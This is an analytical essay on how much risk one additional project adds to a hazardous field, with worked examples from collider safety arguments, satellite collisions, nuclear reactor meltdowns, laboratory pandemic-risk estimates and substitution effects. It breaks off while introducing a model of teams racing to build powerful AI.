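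Suppose a report puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that its argument is seriously flawed and, if it is, a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe. The possibility of a flaw then adds a risk of one in a million, so the real risk is about a thousand times the report's figure. The same correction would hardly change a reported risk of 10%, but it matters a great deal when the reported risk is tiny. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) attributes one such figure to Michelangelo Mangano, a physicist who worked on the LHC's safety. He put the probability that the LHC would cause a black-hole disaster below 10⁻⁴⁰, which is far smaller than the chance of error in any human argument.

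A one in a thousand chance of a serious flaw is not a pessimistic estimate. Ord and colleagues cite an analysis of medical journals estimating that between one in a thousand and one in a hundred papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. The supernova argument for RHIC had about 30 steps, so even a one in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance that the argument contained a mistake. Experts in the physical sciences have also made mistakes when they knew the stakes were high. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of four to eight megatons, but the bomb produced fifteen because their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7.

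If several projects rely on the same safety argument, a flaw in it is a common cause. Here q is the chance of a flaw, and r is the chance that a project causes the catastrophe if there is one. The risk from one project alone is one in a million, but the combined risk from ten depends on what r, the second "one in a thousand", represents. It may represent chance events that happen separately at each project, as when a flawed procedure occasionally lets a virus escape, and ten projects then carry almost ten times the risk of one. Or it may represent uncertainty about a single fact, such as whether nature permits dangerous strangelets that any collider would make, in which case ten projects carry no more risk than one.

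A second safety argument helps if it would still hold when the first one failed. Ord and colleagues praise the LHC's analysis of black holes for having layers of this kind: black holes would evaporate, even stable ones would be harmless for other reasons, and old stars would not exist if the dangerous kinds were possible. But safety arguments can share flaws, just as projects can. Kent warns that RHIC's theoretical arguments and its astronomical bounds were not independent, because the bounds also rested on theory.

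The later history of the RHIC argument shows how hard such flaws are to remove. The collider had run for five years before Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that Earth's own survival was biased evidence. They replaced it with evidence that did not depend on Earth having survived, such as the survival of the other planets. Vacuum decay needed a different argument, because it would travel at the speed of light and nobody could see it coming. Tegmark and Bostrom reasoned that if catastrophes were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early. Because Earth formed late, they concluded that catastrophes happen at most about once per billion years. They assumed that cosmic rays do the same thing at least a thousand times more often than colliders do, which gave a risk from colliders of at most one in a trillion (10⁻¹²) per year.

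Ord and colleagues present this as a correction of the original flaw, but Kent argues in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* that it contains a fundamental error. If disasters strike existing planets at a constant rate, a planet that formed late is just as likely to survive its first few billion years as one that formed early, so we can't infer the rate from Earth's age. This objection is weaker for vacuum decay, which would also prevent new planets from forming in the affected region. Kent's other objection, which applies to every scenario, is that on cautious assumptions natural collisions outnumber the relevant artificial ones by a factor of only ten, not a thousand.

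### When projects endanger one another

So far the projects have had no effect on one another. But a damaged reactor can drive workers away from the one next to it, and a competitor can make everyone hurry. The simplest model gives each project an isolated risk p and each pair of projects an extra risk e. A project that joins n others creates n new pairs, so as long as the total is small:

marginal risk = p + ne

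If p is 0.1%, e is 0.01% and there are already ten projects, the next one adds 0.2 percentage points, which is twice its isolated risk. If there are already thirty, it adds 0.4 points. Overlap between failures reduces these figures slightly, but by much less than the pairs add. A regulator who approves each project on its isolated risk would underestimate the risk added by every project after the first.

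Collisions in orbit follow this pattern. A lone satellite can explode, but it can't collide with another satellite. *An Orbital House of Cards* (2025) explains that the rate of close encounters depends heavily on how densely objects fill a region. If the number of objects doubles, twice as many objects can each collide with about twice as many others. The number of collisions therefore grows roughly with the square of the number of objects, provided that their sizes and orbits stay similar and no operator steers a satellite to avoid a collision.

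Avoidance manoeuvres prevent many collisions, but the number of potential collisions still grows with the square of the number of satellites. In *Critical Sizes of Satellite Constellations* (2026), Lewis assumes that manoeuvres cut the collision rate by 99%, and considers this optimistic. Ten times as many satellites would cancel that reduction, because there would be a hundred times as many potential collisions. The number of active satellites in low Earth orbit rose by nearly 12,000 in the five years to July 2026, and companies have plans for more than 1.8 million.

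The paper on the orbital house of cards also proposes the CRASH Clock, which estimates how soon a catastrophic collision would be likely if satellites stopped avoiding one another. Space Daily's *In 2018, low Earth orbit still had months of margin* (2026) reports that this time fell from 164 days in 2018 to 5.5 days in 2025. The clock measures how much safety in orbit depends on steering satellites away from one another, and it does not forecast when the next collision will happen.

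Each collision can also cause others. *Collision frequency among non maneuverable objects* (2026) recounts that in 1978 Kessler and Cour-Palais described a chain reaction in which fragments hit satellites and make more fragments, until low orbits become unusable for decades. The 2009 collision between an American Iridium satellite and a defunct Russian one produced more than 2,300 pieces of debris, according to *Chain Reactions in Space* (2025). That paper also reports that experts disagree about whether a chain reaction has begun. Unlike a single collision, which is a repeatable disaster, a chain reaction that closed an orbit for decades would be close to a once-only catastrophe for the people who depend on that orbit.

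Regulators still tend to assess satellites one at a time. Lewis says they usually treat the risk of hitting a large object as zero while a satellite can manoeuvre, and rarely consider the combined risk of a constellation, a fleet that provides one service. He calculated a critical size for each of 16 constellations, assuming its orbit was otherwise empty, and found that nine exceeded it. In the milder cases, fragments would build up to a higher but stable level. In the "runaway" cases they would multiply without limit, although the model does not predict when.

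The operator Eutelsat has two of the constellations, OneWeb with 637 satellites and Eutelsat Next with 528. Lewis finds that each is below the runaway size separately, but that together they exceed it. The combined fleet no longer exceeds it if its satellites last eight years instead of five, because fewer replacements then have to travel through lower orbits. An assessor who reviewed each fleet separately could therefore approve both and still allow a runaway.

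However, explosions and other breakups still produce more debris than collisions do, according to the European Space Agency's annual survey of the space environment (ESA 2026). In the model, this means that p still matters more than the pairs for creating new fragments. But ESA also finds that operators do not follow the current rules well enough to keep orbits usable in the long term, and the pairs will matter more as the number of satellites grows.

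### Telling the cases apart

An assessor can tell the cases apart by imagining two changes to another project. In the first, the assessor learns that the other project has failed without physically damaging this one. If that news should raise the estimate of this project's risk, the two share a cause, and this project probably adds less than p(1 − Q). In the second, the other project closes and nobody learns anything new. If the closure makes this project safer, the two endanger each other, and this project may add more than its isolated risk. If neither change affects this project's estimated risk, the risks are independent and p(1 − Q) applies.

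The first test needs care because almost any two projects have something in common. *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures* (2022), a study of digital control systems in nuclear plants, explains that a common-cause failure needs both a cause and a "coupling factor" that lets the cause reach several components. If two laboratories buy protective suits from the same supplier, a weak seam is the cause and the supplier is the coupling factor. The assessor also has to estimate r, the chance that a laboratory with the faulty suits would release a virus. If r is 1%, the shared supplier hardly reduces the risk the second laboratory adds, but if r is 90%, the second laboratory adds only a tenth of the risk it would pose alone.

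Some fields will pass both tests. Suppose eleven projects share the danger in the third row of the table, and competition between each pair adds another 0.01 percentage points of risk. The eleventh project adds about 0.001 points through the shared danger and 0.1 points by competing with the other ten. A developer who mentioned only the shared danger would understate the project's marginal risk by a factor of about 100.

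## What do reactors and high-containment laboratories show?

Nuclear power is a good test of this arithmetic because engineers have calculated the risks of individual reactors for fifty years, and enough reactors have run for long enough that several have melted down. There is much less data on high-containment laboratories. Researchers who started from the same report of laboratory infections have produced estimates of the pandemic risk that differ by a factor of millions.

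### How engineers estimate one reactor's risk

The usual measure of a reactor's risk is its core-damage frequency, the expected number of accidents per year of operation that damage the fuel badly enough to endanger the public if the radioactive material escaped. Most plants have never had such an accident, so engineers can't measure the frequency directly. They calculate it using probabilistic risk assessment, which Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016), from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), explain in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking*.

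Analysts first list the events that could start an accident, such as a burst pipe or a loss of outside power. For each event they draw a tree that branches according to whether each safety system works. A second kind of diagram shows which broken parts or human errors would disable a system, and records from working plants supply the failure rates of pumps, valves and generators. Suppose a plant loses outside power once every 20 years, its emergency generators all fail on one in 500 of those occasions, and the operators then fail to restore power in time in one case in five. This sequence would damage the core once in 50,000 years of operation. The analysts add up the frequencies of all such sequences to get the plant's total frequency of core damage.

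Siu and colleagues collected recent estimates of the total frequency of core damage at 61 American reactors. The estimates ranged from about 4 in a million to 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, with an average of about 1 in 20,000. For a fleet of about 100 reactors, that average implies a 0.5% chance of core damage somewhere in the country each year, and 5% over ten years if nothing changes. Studies from the mid-1990s implied twice that risk. Siu and colleagues attribute the fall partly to safer plants and partly to better models, so some of it reflects corrected estimates rather than lower risk.

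Risk estimates can vary widely between similar plants. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019), an American advocacy group, compared Wolf Creek in Kansas with Callaway in Missouri, two plants with the same standardised design. According to the plants' own assessments, some events were 10 to 20 times more likely to damage the core at Callaway. Local conditions and procedures can affect the risk, but an outsider can't tell how much of a twentyfold gap reflects a real difference in risk.

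Siu and colleagues report that even for a single plant, the top of the uncertainty range is usually about ten times the bottom or more. These ranges typically leave out sabotage, ageing and accidents that nobody has thought of. The omissions matter most for new designs, whose estimates run from 2 in a million down to 4 in 100 million. *Nuclear accidents and risk assessments*, from the anti-nuclear group WISE International, reports that the physicist M. V. Ramana called such figures misleading, including the manufacturer Westinghouse's claim that its AP1000 reactor would suffer a core melt about once in two million years. No accident record could confirm that figure within any useful time, and when an estimate is this small, the chance of a flaw in the analysis can outweigh the estimate itself.

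Errors matter less when engineers use one model to compare a plant before and after a change, because many of the errors affect both risk estimates and cancel out. The NRC judges proposed changes by the difference between the two estimates, and regards an increase of one in a million per reactor-year as small. This difference is a marginal risk, but its baseline is a single plant, so it doesn't account for the rest of the fleet.

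### Which accidents count?

Another way to estimate the risk is to divide the number of past accidents by the total number of years that reactors have run. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA, 2026) listed 417 operating power reactors worldwide on 17 July 2026. Their ages add up to about 13,900 years, but that excludes reactors that have closed. Siu and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Cochran that used a world total of 15,400 reactor-years. If roughly 400 reactors have run in each year since then, the total is now about 21,000 reactor-years.

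The table divides different counts of accidents by that total and applies each rate to today's 417 reactors. The first three counts come from studies that Siu and colleagues reviewed, and the fourth is their own. No power reactor has melted down since Fukushima in 2011.

| What counts as an accident | Number | Rate per reactor-year | Average wait, worldwide | Chance within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
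| Any core damage in a reactor that ever supplied the grid | 11 | 1 in 1,900 | 5 years | 89% |
| The same, without doubtful cases | 6 | 1 in 3,500 | 8 years | 70% |
| Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, and Fukushima counted once | 3 | 1 in 7,000 | 17 years | 45% |
| A large release before people nearby could leave (Chernobyl) | 1 | 1 in 21,000 | 50 years | 18% |
| For comparison: core damage, at the average from US assessments | – | 1 in 20,000 | 48 years | 19% |

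The first three rates are three to ten times the average from the American assessments. WISE International cites Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, who report that statistical studies have "almost universally" found that risk assessments understate the danger. But the accidents in these counts varied widely in severity. Siu and colleagues' estimates imply that Chernobyl released about two million times as much radioactive iodine as Three Mile Island. A long list of accidents is therefore useful for estimating how often a reactor will be ruined, but it contains only one case from which to estimate the chance of another Chernobyl.

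Siu and colleagues object that analysts who use a single worldwide rate treat all reactors as alike and unchanging. Chernobyl's reactor differed greatly from American ones, and operators everywhere changed their equipment and procedures after Three Mile Island. They consider the worldwide figures too coarse for regulating a particular plant, but accept that a large gap between the two methods' results should prompt analysts to re-examine their models.

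The dates of the accidents suggest that safety improved. Eight of the eleven happened before 1990, during roughly the first 5,000 reactor-years. The other three all happened at Fukushima, during the roughly 16,000 reactor-years since then. If Fukushima counts as one accident, the rate since 1990 is about one per 16,000 reactor-years, which is close to the average from the American assessments. This comparison favors the industry because it starts just after a run of accidents. A single accident is also compatible with a true rate several times higher or lower.

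The record can be slow to settle such a question, as a 1985 forecast shows. That year the NRC told Congress that a typical core-melt frequency was 3 in 10,000 per reactor-year, which gave a 45% chance of at least one meltdown among 100 reactors over 20 years. In 1990 the agency responded to a proposed statement about the likelihood of a severe core melt in the coming decade. It advised "considerable caution" about averages from its 1985 estimates, according to a record of the reply released by the NRC (2024).

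No American reactor melted down in those 20 years, but that outcome had a 55% chance even if the forecast was right. American reactors have now logged about 4,000 reactor-years since 1985 without a meltdown. The chance of this is about 30% at the 1985 rate and about 82% at the newer rate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, so the record favours the newer rate by less than three to one.

### Three meltdowns on one site

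In March 2011 an earthquake cut the Fukushima Dai-ichi plant off from the power grid, and a tsunami flooded most of its emergency generators. Three of the six reactors were running, and all three melted down. Siu and colleagues report that fuel damage began after an estimated 4 hours in Unit 1, 42 hours in Unit 3 and 77 hours in Unit 2.

During those hours, each failure made the others harder to prevent. A hydrogen explosion at Unit 1 damaged cables that workers had laid to bring power to Unit 2. An explosion at Unit 3 then wrecked hoses and fire engines. Hydrogen from Unit 3 flowed through shared pipes into Unit 4, whose reactor held no fuel, and blew apart the building. Sharing also helped in one case, when a surviving generator at Unit 6 supplied Unit 5 as well.

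A simplified example shows the error in assessing such units one at a time. Suppose three reactors on one site each have a core-damage frequency of 1 in 10,000 per year, and half of this comes from earthquakes and floods that would always destroy all three. If the reactors are treated as independent, the chance of at least one meltdown in a year is about 3 in 10,000, and the chance of all three melting down that year is one in a trillion. The correct figures are 2 in 10,000 and 1 in 20,000. Assuming independence therefore overstates the chance of an accident by half and understates the chance of a triple meltdown by a factor of 50 million.

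A fourth reactor on that site would add 1 in 20,000 to the chance of an accident. It would add twice as much to the expected number of damaged reactors, because it would also melt down in every disaster that destroyed the other three. The example leaves out explosions, evacuations and exhausted staff, which would raise both figures.

Fukushima raises the same counting problem, because three reactors melted down at one plant. The right count is three for predicting how many reactors will melt down and one for predicting how often a plant will have a nuclear emergency. Either way, the three meltdowns had one cause and so are a single piece of evidence, which makes the margin of error wider than it would be for three separate accidents.

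### Four infections in 2,044 laboratory-years

Laboratories that handle dangerous organisms work at four biosafety levels. The two highest are BSL-3, which has controlled access and directed airflow, and BSL-4, where sealed suits or cabinets separate workers from the most dangerous viruses. American laboratories that hold "select agents", organisms and toxins that the government lists as dangerous, must report accidental infections. They reported eleven from 2004 to 2010, four of them at BSL-3.

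The register listed an average of 292 laboratories during those seven years, or 2,044 laboratory-years in total. In *The consequences of a lab escape of a potential pandemic pathogen*, Klotz and Sylvester (2014) divide the four infections by this total and get 0.2% per laboratory per year. At that rate, the formula for at least one event gives ten laboratories an 18% chance of an escape over ten years.

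Klotz and Sylvester point out that their rate is too low for a BSL-3 laboratory. All four infections happened at BSL-3, but the 2,044 laboratory-years include BSL-2 and BSL-4 laboratories, because the government did not publish separate figures. If half the laboratories were BSL-3, the BSL-3 rate would be 0.4%. On the other hand, the worry is about influenza, and none of the infections involved a virus.

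A laboratory-made pandemic requires three steps. A worker catches the virus (infection) and carries it outside before anyone notices (release), and the virus then spreads from person to person until nobody can contain it. Most infections stop before the last step. None of the eleven infected workers is known to have infected anyone else, according to *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* (Merler, Ajelli and colleagues, 2013).

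### From infection to pandemic

Lynn Klotz, a biochemist at the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, updated the calculation in 2019 in *The Potential Pandemic Influenza Research Enterprise*. The paper considers 14 institutions that worked on especially dangerous influenza viruses, including bird flu that scientists had altered to spread through the air between mammals. The calculation counts only infections that laboratories failed to detect or report, and treats each one as a release.

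The select-agent reports for 2003 to 2017 cover 4,067 institution-years and contain ten clear cases of this kind, plus four more that might qualify. The annual risk is therefore between 0.25% and 0.34% per institution. At that rate, fourteen institutions operating for five years (70 institution-years) would have a 16% to 21% chance of at least one release.

Klotz then repeated the calculation with incident reports that laboratories had sent to the National Institutes of Health (NIH). These contained 13 undetected or unreported infections among 58 institutions. The result was an annual risk of 1.6% to 2.8% and a 68% to 87% chance of a release over five years.

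Klotz calls the gap between the two datasets a mystery but suggests some partial explanations. Four of the NIH infections were latent tuberculosis, which spreads easily through the air. Many of the 13 were also the first incident their institution had reported. Klotz's higher estimate counts an institution's years only from its first report, so it leaves out any earlier years of safe operation. The lower estimate assumes that all 58 institutions had operated since 2004 with no earlier infections.

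To get from release to pandemic, Klotz assumes that 15% of releases would start one. The lower select-agent rate then gives the following chain:

- An infection that nobody detects or reports has a probability of 0.246% per institution per year.
- Klotz assumes that every such infection leads to a release, so the probability of a release is also 0.246%.
- If 15% of releases start a pandemic, the probability of a pandemic is 0.037% per institution per year.
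- Over 70 institution-years, the total risk of at least one pandemic is about 2.5%.

With the highest NIH rate, the same chain gives about 26%.

The 15% is a weak step in this calculation. Klotz took it from a range of 5% to 40% and supported the lower part with a figure of 5% to 15% from Merler and colleagues. But in the passage that Klotz and Sylvester had quoted five years earlier, this figure is the chance that nobody detects the escape. In *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014) read the same study as giving a 10% to 20% chance that an infection would escape control. They used a range of 5% to 60% to estimate a pandemic risk of 0.01% to 0.1% per laboratory-year.

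How far an infection spreads also depends on the virus and on the laboratory's precautions. In *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections*, Cohen, Ren and colleagues (2026) simulated a laboratory with 20 workers in a community of 1,000 people. One worker caught a virus similar to the original strain of the COVID-19 virus. With no routine testing, the infection grew into an outbreak of at least 50 people in 42% of the simulations. Weekly tests cut this to between 20% and 30%, depending on how accurate the tests were and how quickly infected workers went into isolation. An outbreak of 50 people is far from a pandemic, but the simulations show that a cheap precaution could halve the risk of an infection spreading that far.

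Klotz also estimates that a pandemic that infected 15% of the world and killed 2% of those infected would cause about 23 million deaths. Each institution would then be responsible for about 8,700 expected deaths per year of research. If the virus were only as deadly as seasonal flu, each would be responsible for 109.

### Once in 33 billion years

Ron Fouchier, a virologist at Erasmus MC in Rotterdam, helped make bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. In *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015), he starts from the same American infection reports. He takes the risk per person with access to a laboratory and multiplies it by a series of reduction factors to account for the precautions in his own laboratory.

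| Step in Fouchier's calculation | Adjustment | Upper limit per person per year |
|---|---|---|
| No viral infections in 70,000 person-years | – | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Sealed cabinets, training and work in pairs | divide by 10 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Vaccination | cut by 65% | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Antiviral drugs after an exposure | cut by 80% | 1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Highest earlier estimate that an infection spreads | multiply by 0.6 | 6 × 10⁻⁸ |
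| Treated workers shed less virus | divide by 100 | 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Quarantine after an exposure | divide by 100 | 6 × 10⁻¹² |
| Virus adapted to ferrets, not humans | divide by 2 | 3 × 10⁻¹² |

Ten people have access to the laboratory, so Fouchier expects an infection there to spread to someone else less than once in 33 billion years. Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimates of the likelihood of a pandemic are at least three million times higher.

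Lipsitch and Inglesby answered Fouchier in *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”* (2015). One of their objections concerns the first row. When nobody has observed an event, its true rate could still be as high as about three divided by the number of years observed. The absence of viral infections in 2,044 laboratory-years is therefore compatible with a rate of up to 0.15% a year, nearly as high as the original 0.2%.

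Lipsitch and Inglesby also call the factor of ten for safety measures arbitrary, and say that part of the reduction for vaccines and drugs double-counts their protection. Many workers in the American data already had vaccines or prompt treatment, so the observed infections happened despite that protection. Lipsitch and Inglesby think vaccines and drugs would reduce the risk of an infected worker spreading the virus by a factor of five to eight, not a hundred, and only if somebody noticed the infection in time.

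The main weakness of Fouchier's calculation is that he multiplies the reductions as if each safeguard worked or failed independently. Drugs after an exposure, the reduced shedding that results from them, and quarantine all depend on someone noticing the exposure, so all three fail together if a worker is infected without anyone realising.

Lipsitch and Inglesby also describe three incidents at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in which staff sent dangerous material out of a secure laboratory, believing it was harmless or contained no dangerous virus. The sending laboratory's sealed cabinets and trained staff can't protect people in the laboratory that receives the material. Suppose the safeguards worked exactly as Fouchier assumes in 99% of cases but had no effect in the other 1%. Based on Lipsitch and Inglesby's range for an unprotected laboratory, the pandemic risk would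 be between one in a million and one in 100,000 per year. This is a hundredth of their estimate but more than 30,000 times Fouchier's.

Fouchier is right that a careful laboratory can be much safer than average, and that an estimate should reflect this. He concludes that the research should resume if every participating laboratory adopts comparable precautions. The total risk depends heavily on whether they all do. If 13 of the 14 institutions reduced their risk to almost nothing and one remained at Klotz's average, the total risk would fall by about 13/14, and nearly all the remaining risk would come from that one institution.

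Fouchier also compares the laboratory risk with the natural one. Influenza pandemics have occurred about every 30 years, so he expects the next one to come from nature. He may well be right, but his comparison, like the asteroid test for colliders, is no reason to accept an additional, avoidable risk.

### How many laboratories could start a pandemic?

Cohen and colleagues report that 51 BSL-4 laboratories were operating in 2023, with three more under construction and 15 planned. Merler and colleagues reported 38 for 2010 and 2011. Nobody knows the number of BSL-3 laboratories. Cohen and colleagues say there are at least thousands, and probably more each year. Merler and colleagues cite a 2008 count of 1,362 in the United States.

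Critics of the high estimates object that very few of these laboratories do work that could start a pandemic. Anthrax, for example, does not spread from person to person, and an outbreak of a disease like Ebola would be hard to miss. The objection is correct about the total number of laboratories. If all 1,362 American BSL-3 laboratories had Klotz's pandemic risk of 0.037% a year, they would start a pandemic about every two years.

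Klotz avoids this mistake by counting only institutions that published relevant influenza experiments. *Minimum Estimate of Number of Labs Influenza PPP Research Enterprise* (Klotz, 2019) describes the search, which covered abstracts from 2012 to November 2018 and found 14 institutions. This is a minimum because the search missed unpublished work and some papers in other languages. In 2012, Klotz and Sylvester used a much wider definition that included laboratories working on SARS. They counted 42 institutions and calculated an 80% chance of an escape within 13 years. Klotz has since called those results out of date.

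The narrower count does not fully answer the objection, because Klotz's infection rate still comes from other organisms. The select-agent infections were mostly with bacteria such as *Brucella*, which causes a fever that people usually catch from animals. Klotz defends using data from other organisms in *Human error in high-biocontainment labs* (2019). Human error caused 67% of the incidents in one dataset and 79% in the other, and people drop containers or prick themselves with needles whatever the organism. This is a good argument that exposures happen in influenza laboratories too, but it is weaker evidence about infections, since organisms differ in how easily they infect an exposed person. Workers may also take more care with a virus that could kill millions.

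*Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* reports that a separate assessment for the US government, by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, put the risk of a pandemic from an accident in American research of this type at 0.002% to 0.1% a year. The article assumes that a quarter of the research takes place in the United States, which would make the worldwide risk from accidents 0.008% to 0.4% a year. It then doubles this range to allow for deliberate misuse. Klotz's figure for the 14 institutions, 0.5% a year, is slightly above the top of the worldwide range for accidents.

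No newer study in this debate has replaced Klotz's count of 14. Cohen and colleagues repeat the estimate of a 2.5% pandemic risk over five years and think the real figure is probably higher. They note that Klotz considered only one class of pathogen and that the number of high-containment laboratories has grown since 2017. The omission of other pathogens is a good reason to expect a higher total, but the growth in laboratories is a weaker one, because a new laboratory adds to this risk only if it works on something that could cause a pandemic.

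### What moves the total

Very little of the disagreement comes from the arithmetic. For Klotz's 14 institutions over five years, adding the lower annual risks gives a 17% chance of a release, and the exact formula gives 16%. With the earlier count of 42 institutions, the chance would be 40%. The highest NIH rate raises it to 87%, and Fouchier's infection rate lowers it to less than 0.01%.

There is little doubt about how many reactors there are. The World Nuclear Association's *World Nuclear Power Reactors & Uranium Requirements* lists 443 "operable" reactors, using a wider definition than the IAEA's, but the two counts differ by only 6%. The risk per reactor is still uncertain by a factor of about ten after 21,000 reactor-years, even though reactor accidents are hard to hide. Laboratories have far fewer relevant years on record, and the infections that matter most go unnoticed.

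Expert models do not remove this uncertainty. An official assessment of a planned animal-disease laboratory in Kansas implied a 70% chance that foot-and-mouth virus would escape and cause an infection within 50 years, and a revision cut that figure to 0.11%. A National Research Council committee criticised the new figure for "overly optimistic and unsupported estimates of human error rates" (quoted by Klotz and Sylvester). In *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed*, Ritterson and Casagrande (2017), whose firm carried out the US government's assessment, call for basic research into how laboratory accidents happen.

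Uncertainty about the rate also acts like a common cause, because an error in the rate would affect every laboratory in the calculation. Suppose the lowest select-agent rate and the highest NIH rate are equally likely to be right. The chance of a release within five years is then 51%, the average of the 16% and 87% that the two rates give. Averaging the rates before applying the formula would give 66%, because the formula treats the laboratories as independent.

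The laboratories can also endanger one another directly. Klotz describes how a US Defense Department laboratory sent live anthrax to almost 200 laboratories worldwide over 12 years because its staff believed they had killed the bacteria. One faulty procedure exposed all the recipients, and they could not have foreseen the danger from their own accident records. *The pandemic risk of an accidental lab leak of enhanced flu virus* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2020) lists both this kind of mistake and deliberate release by a worker among the ways a virus could escape. Klotz's figure of 16% to 21% covers only undetected or unreported infections, so it excludes both routes.

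How much risk a fifteenth institution adds depends on whether the assessor measures releases or pandemics. At the highest NIH rate, the other 14 have an 87% chance of causing a release within five years, so the new institution adds only 13% of the release risk it would pose alone. But most releases don't start a pandemic. The other 14 have only a 26% chance of causing one, so the new institution adds 74% of the pandemic risk it would pose alone, or about 1.6 percentage points. An assessor who used the 13% figure for pandemics would understate the new institution's contribution by a factor of more than five.

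## How much does a builder add if someone else would build anyway?

The 1.6-percentage-point figure for a fifteenth influenza institution is based on the assumptions that the other fourteen would behave the same without it and that nobody would open another in its place. If either assumption is wrong, the new institution's marginal risk could be much smaller or much larger than its isolated risk, or even negative.

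"Someone else would build it anyway" can mean two things. It can mean that a rival will build whatever happens, so the rival's risk is part of the background risk, Q. If the risks are independent, a new project with isolated risk p still adds p(1 − Q), which is nearly all of p in a fairly safe field. Or it can mean that a rival will build only if the new project doesn't go ahead. The new project then takes the rival's place, and the world would have faced a similar danger without it.

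### The net addition

The substitution rate (s) is the expected number of other projects that go ahead because this one does not. It is 1 if a single replacement is certain, and 0.3 if there is a 30% chance of one.

With the project, the world faces the project's own risk plus the risk from the remaining rivals. Without it, the world faces s times the risk of the displaced project, plus whatever risk the remaining rivals would then pose. If all these risks are small, we can add them up in each case and subtract:

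net addition = own risk − (s × risk of the displaced project) + change in the remaining rivals' risk

Suppose a careful company has an isolated risk of 0.5% and would take the place of a project with a risk of 1%. If s is 0.9, the company adds 0.5 percentage points of risk and removes 0.9, so it lowers the total by 0.4 points. If s is 0.3, it removes only 0.3 points and raises the total by 0.2. The total stays the same when s is 0.5, which is the company's risk divided by the risk of the project it displaces.

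The company's entry might also lead its rivals to take more risk. If five rivals each add 0.1 points of risk, they add 0.5 points in total, which turns the 0.4-point reduction into a 0.1-point increase.

| Substitution rate (s) | Company's own risk | Risk it displaces | Extra risk from rivals | Net addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0 | −0.4 points |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 | +0.2 points |
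| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | +0.1 points |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 | +0.7 points |

With that reaction, the company leaves the overall risk unchanged only if s is 1. To make the world safer, it would have to displace more than one such project on average.

If rivals don't react, a high background risk shrinks the net addition but does not change its sign. If Q is 20%, the reduction of 0.4 points becomes 0.32. A mistake about the company's own safety is more serious because it can change the sign. If the company believes its risk is 0.5% but the true figure is 1%, then at s = 0.9 the company believes it has lowered the total risk by 0.4 points when it has raised it by 0.1.

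### What makes a replacement likely

The substitution rate is close to 1 when demand is fixed. If a government has decided to fund exactly one laboratory to study a virus and the winning bidder withdraws, the contract goes to the runner-up. The rate is lower when demand exists only because of this project, as when a donor funds a scientist whose ideas nobody else shares.

Scarce staff and materials also raise s. If only thirty people know how to do the work, a new project has to hire people who would otherwise have worked on something similar. A large project could hire enough of these people to prevent two smaller ones, which would make s greater than 1. But a project that trains newcomers makes staff less scarce, and some of those newcomers may later leave to start their own projects.

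A refusal may also delay a project without preventing it. Suppose the danger builds up at a constant rate over ten years and a replacement would open two years late. It would run for eight of those years, so the careful company would displace only 80% of the replacement's risk. With a 90% chance of a replacement, s is effectively 0.72, and the company lowers the total by 0.22 points instead of 0.4. A delay does less to reduce the danger from a single hazardous experiment, which is just as risky two years later unless someone has used the time to develop a vaccine or a safer method.

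### When many people could do the same thing

One refusal achieves less when more people can go ahead. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) models a group in which any member can carry out an initiative alone, such as publishing a dangerous discovery. Every member cares only about the common good and estimates the initiative's value with an independent random error.

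If the initiative does harm equal to one standard deviation of those errors, each person has about a 16% chance of mistaking it for a good idea. The chance that at least one of N people makes this mistake is 1 − 0.84ᴺ, the same formula as for accidents at independent projects.

| People who could act | Chance that at least one goes ahead | Chance that another goes ahead if a willing person refuses |
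|---|---|---|
| 2 | 29% | 16% |
| 4 | 50% | 40% |
| 10 | 82% | 79% |
| 20 | 97% | 96% |

For a discovery, the last column is the substitution rate s, because a discovery only needs to be published once. The same is true for the careful company if the market has room for only one project. In that case, the company's entry would raise the total risk if there were two other potential builders (s of about 0.3) but lower it if there were thirteen (s of about 0.9).

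Bostrom and colleagues call this pattern the unilateralist's curse, and they see it as a reason for restraint. If only one person in a group of twenty favours an initiative, that person has probably made the group's largest error. In one version of the model, each person in a group of two should act only if their estimate of the benefit exceeds about half a standard deviation. In a group of four, the threshold rises to a full standard deviation. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, also stresses that the curse does not affect every kind of agent.

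A long list of capable people can also make s look higher than it is. If nineteen of the twenty have already considered the project and turned it down, they are unlikely to step in when the last one refuses. But s can be high even in a small group if its members make the same mistakes. For example, two people who trust the same faulty report will probably both want to go ahead.

The physicist Joseph Rotblat faced this kind of uncertainty in 1939. As Bostrom and colleagues recount, he realised that uranium fission could produce a chain reaction and assumed, correctly, that scientists elsewhere were doing similar experiments. At first he vowed to tell nobody. When war broke out, he decided that the Germans were probably working on a bomb, so he told colleagues, which set off Britain's atomic bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat and left the Manhattan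 Project.

### How a newcomer can make rivals less careful

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how competition could affect safety when several teams race to build the first powerful AI system. Each team has a random skill level between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a level of care between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of skill minus care wins. The winner's level of care is the probability that its system works safely; otherwise, there is a disaster.

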